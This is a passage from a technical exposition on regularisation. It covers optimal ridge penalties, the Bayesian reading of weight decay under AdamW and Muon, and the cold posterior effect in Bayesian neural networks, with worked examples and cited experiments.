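A Bayesian can answer that these examples refute the isotropic prior but not the correspondence between priors and penalties. If each weight has its own prior variance, its matching penalty strength is σ² divided by that variance. In the top row of the last table, the weights on the 50 high-variance features each have variance 4/50 = 0.08, and the remaining weights are zero. With σ² = 1, the matched penalty is 1/0.08 = 12.5 on those 50 weights and infinite on the others, and it gives an excess error of 0.91. The best ordinary ridge penalty, λ = 8, gives 3.43, and λ = 50 gives 3.80.

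Wu and Xu proved a general version for penalty matrices that share their principal directions with the feature covariance, tuning the overall strength of each. The matrix with the lowest prediction error is the inverse of the signal's variance along those directions, as the Gaussian prior suggests. This matrix does not depend on the noise level or the feature variances. The result supports the Bayesian reading well because the proof compares prediction errors and uses only the second moments of the weights, without assuming they are Gaussian.

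Matching the prior requires tuning the penalty's strength as well as its shape. Wu and Xu found that, in the λ → 0 limit, using the inverse signal variance as the penalty matrix minimises only the bias. Using the feature covariance, which penalises high-variance directions most, minimises the variance. A compromise between the two may therefore work better than the matched prior for a user who requires an exact fit to noisy labels.

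The reply also assumes that we know the variance of the weights along each direction. We can estimate the feature covariance from unlabelled inputs, but the weight variances are difficult to estimate from a single regression. Estimating one shared prior variance by marginal likelihood does not help, because every positive variance gives a positive λ. Wu and Xu suggest using a power of the feature covariance as the penalty matrix and choosing the exponent by cross-validation. In their simulations, some powers predicted better than ordinary ridge. A negative best λ is then a useful sign that the prior has the wrong shape, but changing the shape is a better remedy than using the negative λ.

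In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), Pratik Patil, Jin-Hong Du and Ryan Tibshirani showed that a negative λ can be best when test data come from a different distribution than the training data, even with isotropic features or fewer weights than examples. This can happen when only the relation between inputs and labels changes. In the earlier regression with one training example, x = 2 and y = 3, setting σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5 gave λ = 2 and a weight of 1. If the true weight at test time is twice what it was in training, the best estimate is 2, and the ridge formula gives this with λ = −1, since 6/(4 − 1) = 2.

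The prior for the training weight was already correct, so no change of prior explains this. The quantity to predict has changed, and a Bayesian would keep λ = 2 and double the prediction. With several directions, this is also more accurate than using a negative λ, because the value of λ that doubles the estimate, 1 − d²/2, differs from one direction to the next. The best penalty under a shift therefore reflects both the weights and the shift, and it would be a mistake to read it as a prior scale.

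### When ridge beats every other filter

Comparing ridge penalties with one another leaves open whether a different kind of shrinkage would predict better. Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, compared ridge with a large class of alternatives called spectral filters. A filter computes

ŵ = f(XᵀX/n) Xᵀy/n

by applying a function f to the sample variance s along each principal direction of the training inputs. Ridge uses f(s) = 1/(s + c), with the averaged-loss coefficient c. Gradient descent that starts at zero and stops after a fixed number of steps is also a filter, with a different f.

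Their answer depends on two distributions. H gives the share of directions that have each feature variance, and G gives the share of the true squared length r² that lies along directions with each variance. If G and H coincide, the limiting error is an integral over s, with positive weights, of

r²(1 − s f(s))² + σ²(p/n) s f(s)²

We can minimise this separately at each s. Setting the derivative with respect to f(s) to zero gives

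f(s) = 1/(s + (p/n)σ²/r²)

which is ridge with Dobriban and Wager's coefficient. Here the true weights are fixed and the features can have unequal variances, so the result needs neither a random draw of the weights nor isotropic features.

Stark and colleagues also proved a converse for noisy labels, under regularity conditions on the feature variances. No ridge penalty with λ > 0 is the best continuous filter unless G and H have the same proportions over the positive variances. In the example with 50 features of variance 5 and 150 of variance 1, the weights on the 50 must make up a quarter of the total squared length, but a single weight could account for that whole quarter. The condition is therefore much weaker than requiring the weights to look Gaussian, and a typical draw from an isotropic Gaussian prior satisfies it when p is large.

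Features with zero variance change only the strength of the penalty, λ. If 100 of 200 features are constant at zero and carry none of the signal, the theorem's formula lowers λ from 50 to 25, the value for a model with 100 weights. If the weights on the constant features account for part of the squared length of the true weight vector, λ has to be larger, because less of the signal can be learned from the data.

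When p > n and all feature variances are bounded away from zero, the shortest exact fit is the best filter only if the labels have no noise and G = H. This is consistent with the examples in which λ → 0 beats every positive λ on noisy labels, because in those examples the shortest fit is the best only among the ridge fits considered. Under the theorem's conditions, some other filter has a lower error.

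A matched anisotropic penalty can do better still because the prior identifies which 150 features to remove. Such a penalty is generally not a filter, since a filter treats directions according to how much the training inputs vary along them.

### Estimating the strength from one sample

The formula pσ²/r² requires the noise variance and the length of the true weights, which users rarely know. Timmermans and Alvarez derived an equation for the best λ that also uses the direction of the weights. They fixed the training inputs, considered new labels at those inputs, and set the derivative of the expected error to zero. The result can be written as

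λ = σ²/A(λ)

where A(λ) is a weighted average of the squared true weights (vⱼᵀw)² along the singular directions, with weights proportional to dⱼ⁴/(dⱼ² + λ)³. This is σ²/τ² with the prior variance replaced by an average over the weights of one particular problem. If all the squared weights are equal, A does not depend on λ and the usual ratio returns.

Since λ appears on both sides of the equation, the method starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly. For example, suppose σ² = 1 and there are two directions, one with d² = 4 and a squared weight of 1, the other with d² = 1 and a squared weight of 0.25. A starting guess of λ = 1 gives 1.59, then 1.41, then 1.45, and the values settle at 1.44. Timmermans and Alvarez proved that the iteration converges when the noise is small enough.

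To use the equation on real data, they replace the true weights with those from a preliminary ridge fit at λ = 1. If p < n, they estimate the noise from the training errors, corrected for the flexibility of the fit. If p is at least n, training errors are too small to be informative, so they use two-fold cross-validation. They tested the procedure on synthetic data with noise variance 1 and true weight vectors of length 1 in random directions. For features whose variances follow a bell-shaped profile, the median squared errors on new labels, noise included, were approximately:

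| Method | n = 100, p = 90 | n = 500, p = 450 | n = 100, p = 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ for the test set | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Iterated equation | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| pσ²/r² with estimated values | 1.29 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| λ = 1 | 1.88 | 2.47 | 3.12 |

The poor results in the third row come from errors in the estimates used to compute pσ²/r². With the true values, pσ²/r² is 90 in the first column and 450 in the second, both inside the confidence intervals for the median best λ. But a preliminary penalty of 1 leaves a lot of noise in the fitted weights. Their length was about 2.7 in the first column and 5.4 in the second, instead of 1, which reduced the estimated λ to about 15 and 20. The iterated equation uses the same noisy weights, and its λ was also too small, about 36 and 148. Its errors stayed fairly close to the minimum because prediction error changes slowly around the best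 λ.

The simpler formula did slightly better on the same kind of features at n = 20 and p = 90% of n, and it also did better at n = 100 when the noise was very low. The tests covered ratios p/n only up to 1.9 and did not include cross-validation of λ itself. Because the true weights pointed in random directions, the tests do not show how the method performs when the signal lies mainly on high-variance features, where the best λ can be negative. The iteration cannot return a negative value, since σ² and A(λ) are both positive.

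## Weight decay in trained networks, 2017 to 2026

Solving a ridge regression gives the exact minimum of the penalised loss, so the penalty can affect the weights only by moving that minimum. A network's optimiser takes a limited number of noisy steps, and shrinking the weights at one step changes the effect of later steps. Weight decay can therefore help or harm a network for reasons unrelated to a prior.

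Let L̄ be the loss averaged over the n training examples, ε the learning rate, and c the decay coefficient that the user sets. The penalty strength is then λ = nc.

### Layers that normalise their inputs

Many networks use batch normalisation, which takes the weighted sum entering a unit, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's weights by ten multiplies the sum, its mean and its standard deviation by ten, so the output stays the same. Weights of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) give the same function, but the sum-of-squares penalty is 100 times smaller for the second pair. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the penalty therefore cannot make the function simpler. The penalised loss has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always lowers it and the output is undefined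 when they reach zero.

The same is true of the prior. Write the p weights of a unit as a length r times a direction u. A Gaussian prior with variance τ² has a density over r and u proportional to

r^(p−1) exp(−r²/2τ²)

which does not contain u. Every direction is equally likely, whatever the value of τ². The likelihood depends only on the direction, so the posterior for the direction does not contain τ² either. Prior variances of 0.01 and 100 give the same prior over functions, the same predictions and the same marginal likelihood.

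Weight decay still affects how a layer trains when rescaling its weights leaves the loss unchanged, because the gradient depends on the length of the weight vector. Multiplying the weights by ten makes the gradient a tenth as large. A gradient step therefore turns the weight vector by an angle proportional to ε/‖w‖², where ε is the learning rate. Van Laarhoven calls this ratio the effective learning rate. Decay keeps the weight vector short, so each step turns it through a larger angle.

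The length settles at a value that we can calculate. Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras one step changes the squared length to

(1 − εc)²‖w‖² + ε²‖g‖²

Let G be the size of the gradient when the weights have length 1, so that ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖. For small εc, the shrinkage and the growth cancel when

‖w‖⁴ = εG²/2c, which gives ε/‖w‖² = √(2εc)/G

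With ε = 0.1, c = 0.0001 and G = 1, the length settles at 4.7, and each step turns the weights by 0.0045 radians, about a quarter of a degree. Doubling the decay has the same effect on this angle as doubling the learning rate. (Van Laarhoven's summary gives √(ε/c) for the effective rate, but his formulas lead to the product.)

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, checked the balance on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained with those two settings. The theory predicts a ratio of gradient length to weight length of √(2c/ε), which is 0.045 here. The normalised layers started with different ratios but soon converged to the predicted one and stayed there.

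Van Laarhoven trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 images. The best learning rate for gradient descent was inversely proportional to the decay coefficient. When he instead rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, the decay coefficient made almost no difference unless it was very large. A penalty that limited the function's complexity would have made a difference in both experiments.

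### Two kinds of decay under Adam

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Let A be the diagonal matrix of these sizes. Under Adam, adding a squared penalty to the loss no longer gives the same steps as shrinking the weights directly:

L2 penalty: w ← w − εA⁻¹(∇L̄ + cw)

Decoupled decay: w ← (1 − εc)w − εA⁻¹∇L̄

The second rule is AdamW, in the form that PyTorch uses. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW and proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces its steps unless A is a multiple of the identity matrix. The paper's version, unlike PyTorch's, does not multiply the decay by the learning rate.

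To find the implied penalty, suppose that the weights stop moving. Under the first rule ∇L̄ = −cw, which is the condition for a minimum of the ordinary penalised loss. Under the second,

∇L̄ = −cAw

If A is held constant, this is the condition for a minimum of L̄ + ½c Σ Aᵢwᵢ². Weights with larger typical gradients receive a stronger penalty. With c = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, a weight whose gradients are typically 0.01 has an implied prior variance of 1/(50,000 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.02. If its gradients were typically 0.1, the variance would be 0.002.

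This is a strange prior, because A depends on the training run. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so when noise dominates A, quadrupling the batch size halves A and doubles the implied prior variance. Multiplying the loss by ten also multiplies A by ten, so AdamW takes the same steps as before, apart from the effect of a small constant that Adam adds to A for stability. With a fixed prior, the same change to the loss would make the data count for more, as dividing the noise variance by ten would.

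In Loshchilov and Hutter's tests on CIFAR-10, Adam with its best L2 penalty did about as well as Adam without one, while AdamW lowered the test error by about 15% relative to Adam. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* that an L2 penalty is also easier to set too high. Test error rose sharply when the penalty's coefficient exceeded 0.05, but a coefficient of 0.5 caused no such rise with AdamW. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the root of a running average of squared gradients, which is often far below 1, so the same coefficient shrinks the weights much faster than in AdamW.

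Tang and colleagues also proved, for a small convolutional network and artificial images, that both methods fit the noise and predict poorly with large batches, even when the decay is well chosen. With small batches and suitable decay, both have test error close to zero, so the penalty alone does not determine which solution Adam finds.

Loshchilov and Hutter offer a different Bayesian account of weight decay, which they credit to Laurence Aitchison. In this account, the best value of each weight changes during training because the other weights keep changing. Between steps, this best value shrinks by a small fraction d and receives Gaussian noise of variance q. Without data, its distribution would settle into a Gaussian with variance of about q/(2d). Decay therefore describes how fast the influence of past values fades, and it implies a scale for the weights only in combination with q.

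### AdamW as a bound on the largest weight

Without gradient noise, A converges to the absolute value of the gradient, so dividing the gradient by A leaves only its sign. A weight can then stop changing either when its gradient is zero or when the sign of the gradient balances the decay, which requires w to equal 1/c or −1/c.

Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW with exact gradients converges, its limit satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss subject to no weight exceeding 1/c in size, where c is the weight decay coefficient. For a convex loss, that limit is the constrained minimum. The theorem assumes that the learning rates never increase and have an infinite sum, and that Adam averages squared gradients over at least as many steps as gradients.

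The matching prior is uniform between −1/c and 1/c. For the slope of the line through three points, with half the mean squared error as the loss, the two kinds of decay give very different results:

| c | Slope with an L2 penalty | Slope with AdamW, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

AdamW leaves the least-squares slope of 1.1 alone until the bound falls below it.

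Xie and Li trained a two-layer language model with exact gradients and decay coefficients of 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within the predicted bounds of 1 and 0.5, respectively, for three choices of Adam's averaging settings. It exceeded them under the default settings because Adam then averages squared gradients over far more steps than gradients, and the decay was too fast for the theory's approximation to hold.

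The bound and the weighted squared penalty are two ends of one formula. Suppose that a weight's gradient has mean g and a noise standard deviation of s, so that A is about √(g² + s²). At rest g/A = −cw, and solving for g gives the slope of the penalty

(s/c)(1 − √(1 − c²w²))

For small weights, the penalty is close to ½csw², the squared penalty with A = s. It becomes steeper as |w| approaches 1/c, and as s goes to zero, only the limit |w| ≤ 1/c remains. With the common setting c = 0.1, the limit is 10, so for most weights in a noisy run the squared part matters more than the limit.

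A similar bound applies to Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices that has become popular since 2025 and gives every direction of its update the same strength. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proved that decay then limits the largest singular value of each matrix to 1/c, if the learning rates have an infinite sum. The bound can matter in practice because, as Apte notes, some matrices in transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can have singular values above 1/c.

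### Three mechanisms in image classifiers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, investigated why weight decay improves test accuracy. In a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-100 with gradient descent, weight decay raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Every layer except the last used batch normalisation, so decay could limit only the last layer's function. Yet applying decay to the last layer alone made little difference, while applying it to the normalised layers produced most of the gain.

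They then trained the network without decay, but after each pass through the data rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the length they had in the run with decay. Each rescaling left the network's current predictions unchanged and affected only its effective learning rate from then on. This closed almost the whole accuracy gap, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. These results are strong evidence for the first mechanism, a higher effective learning rate. They attribute the benefit to the larger random movements that a higher rate produces, which other work had linked to better generalisation.

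The second mechanism is closer to a prior. It appears in networks without normalisation, under an optimiser called K-FAC, which multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of a curvature matrix. One version uses the Gauss–Newton matrix A, the average of JᵀJ over the examples, where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs f with respect to its weights. In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the outputs by tᵏ. Differentiating at t = 1 gives Jw = kf, and therefore

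Aw = k × average of Jᵀf

The average of Jᵀf is the gradient of half the mean squared output, so with the exact matrix, decay acts as a penalty of ½ck times the mean squared output. This penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not change when one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve.

Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear networks with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, the K-FAC version of weight decay penalises the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In their ResNet32 experiments, weight decay reduced the sum of these squared derivatives from 2,765 to 1,074 under gradient descent and from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC. For a VGG16 network without normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.8% under K-FAC but only from 83.2% to 84.9% under gradient descent.

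Weight decay acts through a third mechanism when K-FAC trains networks with normalised layers. The optimiser adds a constant, called damping, to the curvature matrix before inverting it. As the weights of a normalised layer grow, the curvature shrinks with the inverse square of their length, until the damping dominates and K-FAC behaves like plain gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

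D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested the MAP reading more directly. They trained ResNet18 networks with the same decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss and posterior density. Their test errors still differed, and the runs that started with a large learning rate did best. Posterior density at the trained weights therefore does not by itself determine how well a network predicts. The whole posterior could still distinguish the networks, since points of equal density can have different amounts of probability around them.

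Their explanation is that decay stops the weights from growing, which stops the cross-entropy loss from falling to zero and keeps the gradients noisy. They conjecture that this noise favours functions whose outputs change little when the weights change. On Tiny-ImageNet, test error was lowest where εc was about 0.005, for various combinations of ε and c.

### Language models that barely overfit

Large language models often see each piece of text about once, so their loss on new text is close to their training loss even without decay. This leaves little overfitting for a prior to prevent, but developers use decay anyway. D'Angelo and colleagues studied why in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and found that the final training loss was lower with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none.

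Networks trained with weight decay can reach a lower training loss than networks trained without it. This could not happen if training reached the global minimum, because minimising the penalised loss gives a training loss at least as high as minimising the training loss alone. Decay must therefore help the optimiser make more progress in a limited number of steps. To check this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate so that its ratio to the weight norm, ε/‖w‖, matched the runs with decay. The loss curves then matched throughout training.

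Runs with and without weight decay matched only when they used 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a faster 16-bit format, the runs without decay diverged. In a separate test with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while training with decay remained stable. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that decay is rarely useful as an explicit regulariser, though they acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments.

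Decay can also cause problems late in training. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and Defazio showed that this raises the ratio √(2c/ε) towards which normalised layers move. In a model with 120 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens (word fragments), the gradient more than doubled in length towards the end. Multiplying the decay coefficient by the current learning rate divided by its maximum keeps the target ratio constant. This correction removed most of the increase in gradient length and lowered the loss.

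Apte applied the same rule to Muon for a different reason. The total shrinkage per step becomes proportional to ε² instead of ε. If the learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one, the decay is too weak to change where training converges. Gradient descent on a strongly convex loss then converges to the minimum of the unpenalised loss, as if the prior were flat.

In a model with 932 million weights, the rule took 264,000 steps to match the best loss that ordinary decay reached in 374,000. If decay helped mainly as a prior, a rule that removes the prior in the limit should not do better. But the learning rate in this run stopped at a tenth of its peak, so some decay remained. Both runs also used c = 0.1, and a smaller constant decay might have produced part of the same gain.

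### A prior scale or an averaging time

The AdamW update can be rearranged as

w ← (1 − εc)w + εc(−u/c)

where u is Adam's rescaled gradient. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, observed that this makes the weights a moving average of past values of −u/c, with most of the weight on the last 1/(εc) steps. They proposed measuring this averaging time in passes through the data. With 320,000 examples in batches of 100, a pass takes 3,200 steps. If ε = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the average covers 10,000 steps, or about three passes. With four times the data it would cover less than one, and restoring the original number would require c = 0.025.

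Their experiments supported a roughly constant averaging time. They trained two kinds of image classifier for 100 passes on subsets of ImageNet, from 80 images per class to the full 1.28 million images. The best decay coefficient fell steeply as the data grew, while the best averaging time changed much less. A language model trained for about four passes on a quarter, a half or all of a text collection showed the same pattern. The best decay is therefore much stronger when data are scarce and training repeats them many times. The rule raises c sixteenfold from the full image set to the smallest subset.

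A fixed prior predicts the same scaling, since λ = nc stays constant only if c is proportional to 1/n. These experiments therefore cannot show which reading is right, even for small data sets, where overfitting makes a prior most useful.

Changing the width doesn't separate the two explanations either. μP, a widely used recipe for scaling up models, makes the learning rate of hidden layers inversely proportional to their width. To keep the averaging time fixed, c must then grow in proportion to width, and Wang and Aitchison found that the best decay does increase with width. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule by requiring the decay and the gradient update to remain comparable in size as the width grows. If c grew more slowly than the width, decay would have almost no effect in very wide models, and if it grew faster, decay would outweigh the data. But the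 precision of the weights in Neal's prior also grows in proportion to the width.

The two readings give different predictions when the learning rate changes and everything else stays the same:

| Change | Best c under a fixed prior | Best c under a fixed averaging time in passes | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the data | One tenth | One tenth | Falls steeply |
| Twice the width, half the learning rate | Double, with Neal's scaling | Double | Rises |
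| Half the learning rate | Unchanged | Double | Roughly double |
| Four times as many passes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls, perhaps by half |

The evidence in the third row comes from several kinds of training. Van Laarhoven found it with gradient descent, as did D'Angelo and colleagues. Loshchilov and Hutter found that under AdamW the best shrinkage per step (εc in the notation used here) hardly depended on the learning rate. Wang and Aitchison also proved an exact version for networks whose output does not change when all the weights are rescaled. In these networks, multiplying c, the supposed prior precision, by ten leaves every prediction unchanged at every step if the learning rate and initial weights are divided by ten and Adam's stability constant is multiplied by ten. This is because weights a tenth as long have gradients ten times as large.

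Neither reading explains the last row. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs need less decay on the same data. From only a few experiments, they suggested making the shrinkage per step inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Their rule halves the decay when the run is four times as long. Keeping the averaging time at a fixed number of passes would leave the decay unchanged, and keeping it at a fixed fraction of the run would cut the decay to a quarter.

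### Where the prior reading survives

The link between decay and a Gaussian prior still holds if the training run meets the conditions of the original derivation. The loss must be a negative log-likelihood, the weights must affect the function through their size, and the optimiser must converge to a minimum of the penalised loss. Apte's simplest example meets the last two conditions. For a quadratic loss with curvature h and its minimum at w₀, full-batch gradient descent with constant decay converges to

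hw₀/(h + c)

which is the ridge shrinkage factor times the unpenalised solution. In the three-point example, h = 2/3 and w₀ = 1.1, so c = 1/6 gives a slope of 0.88, the MAP estimate under the original prior. Apte presents this shift as a defect of constant decay, because the limit is not the minimum of the training loss. To a Bayesian, it is the prior's proper contribution.

Adam can reach the same point if the penalty is part of the loss and the gradients are exact, because its rescaling does not change where the total gradient is zero. AdamW cannot reach that point, and would leave the slope at 1.1 with c = 1/6 and exact gradients. In a network with many minima, convergence guarantees at most a stationary point of the posterior density, which may not be its highest peak.

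Ordinary training runs rarely meet all these conditions, but some parts of a network come closer to meeting them than others. In the normalised classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained, the width of a Gaussian prior could affect the network's function only in the last layer. Applying weight decay to that layer alone barely changed the test accuracy.

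## Temperature and the cold posterior effect, from 2020

The weight decay experiments compared trained networks, each a single point in weight space, so they could not show how well a Gaussian prior works when predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, as Bayesian inference requires. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) tested this by sampling networks from the posterior. At T = 1, the temperature of ordinary Bayesian inference, the averaged predictions of the sampled networks were worse than those of one network trained by stochastic gradient descent. At temperatures far below one, they were better. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect.

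If the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, no other temperature can beat T = 1 on average. The effect therefore suggests that at least one of the three is wrong, and researchers have blamed each of them.

### Two networks sampled at low temperature

One of the two models was ResNet-20, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The other was a CNN-LSTM, a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, which classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. For ResNet-20, Wenzel and colleagues ran Langevin dynamics with momentum for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks sampled during the run.

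The image classifier's accuracy and cross-entropy both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1 and stayed better down to T = 0.0001. The single conventionally trained network, with an accuracy of 92.2%, did better than the ensemble at T = 1 but worse than the one at T = 0.0001. More samples at T = 1 would not have helped much, since by extrapolation even an infinite ensemble would have had a test cross-entropy of 0.341, still worse than the colder ensembles. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

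These experiments tempered the whole posterior, so cooling left its peaks in place and drew the samples closer to them. The spread around the peaks, which a penalised fit leaves out, therefore made the predictions worse at T = 1.

Poor sampling could also produce the effect, so Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on small networks with data generated from the prior itself. T = 1 has to be best for such data, and they found that it was. The results also agreed closely with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its own errors. In the image experiment, the best temperature stayed below 1 when the batch size changed from 32 to 256.

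### What the prior favours before training

Wenzel and colleagues then examined the functions that the prior produces. They drew weights for the ResNet from the prior and averaged the predicted class probabilities over the training images. A typical draw put most of the probability on a few classes, the same ones for every image, but the average over 100 draws was close to uniform.

The size of the class scores partly explains this. The last layer of a ResNet-20 has 64 inputs. If each is around 1, weights with variance 1 give two classes scores that typically differ by about 11, which is enough to give one class nearly all the probability. But a prior with variances scaled to the number of inputs gave similar results, so something else also contributes.

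Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and Wenzel and colleagues concluded that no simple rescaling would repair the prior. The test was weaker than it looks because most layers of this network use batch normalisation, where the width of a Gaussian prior has no influence on the posterior over functions. The experiment therefore tested only the prior's scale on the remaining weights, mainly those in the last layer.

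Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for better priors by examining trained weights. In a fully connected network trained without a weight penalty on handwritten digits, large weights were more common than a Gaussian predicts, and a Laplace distribution fitted the tails reasonably well. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, weights at neighbouring positions in a filter were correlated. Fortuin and colleagues therefore compared the usual Gaussian prior with Laplace and Student's t priors and, for convolutional networks, with a Gaussian prior in which weights are less correlated the farther apart they are in the filter.

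The results differed by architecture. In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors improved predictions at T = 1 and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, they also removed the effect, but only because they made predictions worse at low temperatures. At T = 1, all the priors did about equally well. The correlated prior improved the ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10 mostly at low temperatures, which made the effect larger. Fortuin and colleagues conclude that a poor prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, but they draw no firm conclusion about convolutional networks.

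### Labels more certain than the likelihood assumes

A wrong likelihood could also produce the effect. In regression, cooling the likelihood corrects a model that assumes too much noise. Ben Adlam and colleagues demonstrated a cold posterior effect of this kind in Gaussian process regression in 2020. Noci, Roth and colleagues point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) that the posterior there has a closed form, so the effect does not require inaccurate inference.

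Classifiers have no noise variance to correct. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) derives a similar correction from the way people assemble image collections. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the organisers keep only the images on which all S agree. If one person chooses label y with probability p(y), all S choose it with probability p(y)ˢ, which is the likelihood tempered at T = 1/S.

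The model also explains why tempered class probabilities sum to less than one. With two labellers and two classes of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the missing 0.18 is the probability that the labellers disagree and the organisers discard the image. A complete likelihood would include the discarded images, but they are usually unavailable. In simulations that ignored them, the best temperature fell as S rose but only roughly matched 1/S.

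Aitchison tested the idea on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Training on one label per image produced a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all the labels nearly eliminated it. This is weak evidence that curation in particular causes the effect, because using 50 labels per image scales up the log-likelihood much as setting T = 1/50 would. Any theory in which the data should get more weight predicts the same result.

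A comparison using galaxy photographs tests curation more directly. One training set contained 2,500 images from those on which volunteers agreed most, and the other contained 2,500 chosen at random. As the temperature fell, the test error fell by a factor of about three for the first set and by only about 20% for the second. When Aitchison added random errors to CIFAR-10 labels, the effect first disappeared and then reversed. Noisy labels increase the loss on confident predictions whatever the reason for the confidence, so this result fits several explanations.

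Noci and colleagues disagree that curation explains the effect in real data. They could produce the effect by curating a data set artificially, and it grew with the strength of the curation, but they did not find it in a real curated data set. They also proposed a test, using random subsets of the data, to separate curation from a poor prior. Each label in a subset is as reliable as before, so if curation causes the effect, the best temperature should stay the same. A prior has more influence when there are fewer examples, so if a poor prior is the cause, the effect should be stronger. They report that the experiment links the effect strongly to the prior.

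### Augmented images and longer sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found little sign of the cold posterior effect. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks, computing the gradient over the whole data set at every step. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They also turned off data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. On both images and film reviews, the networks sampled at T = 1 beat a single trained network and an ensemble of 50 networks.

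When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code, turning off augmentation was enough to remove the effect for the ResNet. The likelihood suggests why. Suppose that an image has K altered versions and each pass through the data uses one at random. The image then contributes, on average,

−(1/K) Σ log p(y | xₖ)

to the loss, so each version's likelihood enters with a power of 1/K, and all K versions together count as one observation. Flipping and cropping as in Wenzel's experiment gives K = 2 × 81 = 162. If the versions were independent observations, the right temperature for the likelihood would be 1/162, or about 0.006. They are far from independent, so the right correction is somewhere between that and 1.

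Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, proved that data augmentation softens the likelihood and makes the posterior underfit the training data. They argued that the training labels in benchmarks such as CIFAR have almost no uncertainty, and that a cold posterior represents this low uncertainty more accurately than T = 1 does. As an alternative to cooling, they proposed a noisy Dirichlet model, which lets the user specify directly how reliable the labels are. It performed competitively on images without tempering.

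The film reviews are harder to reconcile, because neither group augmented them:

| Experiment | Augmentation | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, images | Yes | Below 0.1 |
| The same code, run by Izmailov and colleagues | No | No gain from cooling |
| Wenzel and colleagues, film reviews | No | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, film reviews | No | 1 |

Noci and colleagues cite the third row as proof that the effect does not require augmentation. But the last row comes from the same architecture with a more accurate sampler and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 beat ordinary training at every prior variance they tried. This suggests that the sampler caused the difference, although neither group changed one factor at a time.

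Seth Nabarro and colleagues showed in 2022 that the cold posterior effect can persist under principled Bayesian treatments of data augmentation, according to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026). Noci and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial curation alone, with augmentation alone and with a bad prior alone, so they do not expect a single fix.

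Even accurate sampling at T = 1 did badly on corrupted test images, such as blurred or noisy ones. When the corruption was severe, Izmailov's sampled networks did worse than a single ordinary network, and cooling helped. Linear regression suggests that this can happen because corruption pushes test inputs in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. In those directions, the posterior is as wide as the prior unless cooling narrows it.

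### Underfitting and approximate posteriors

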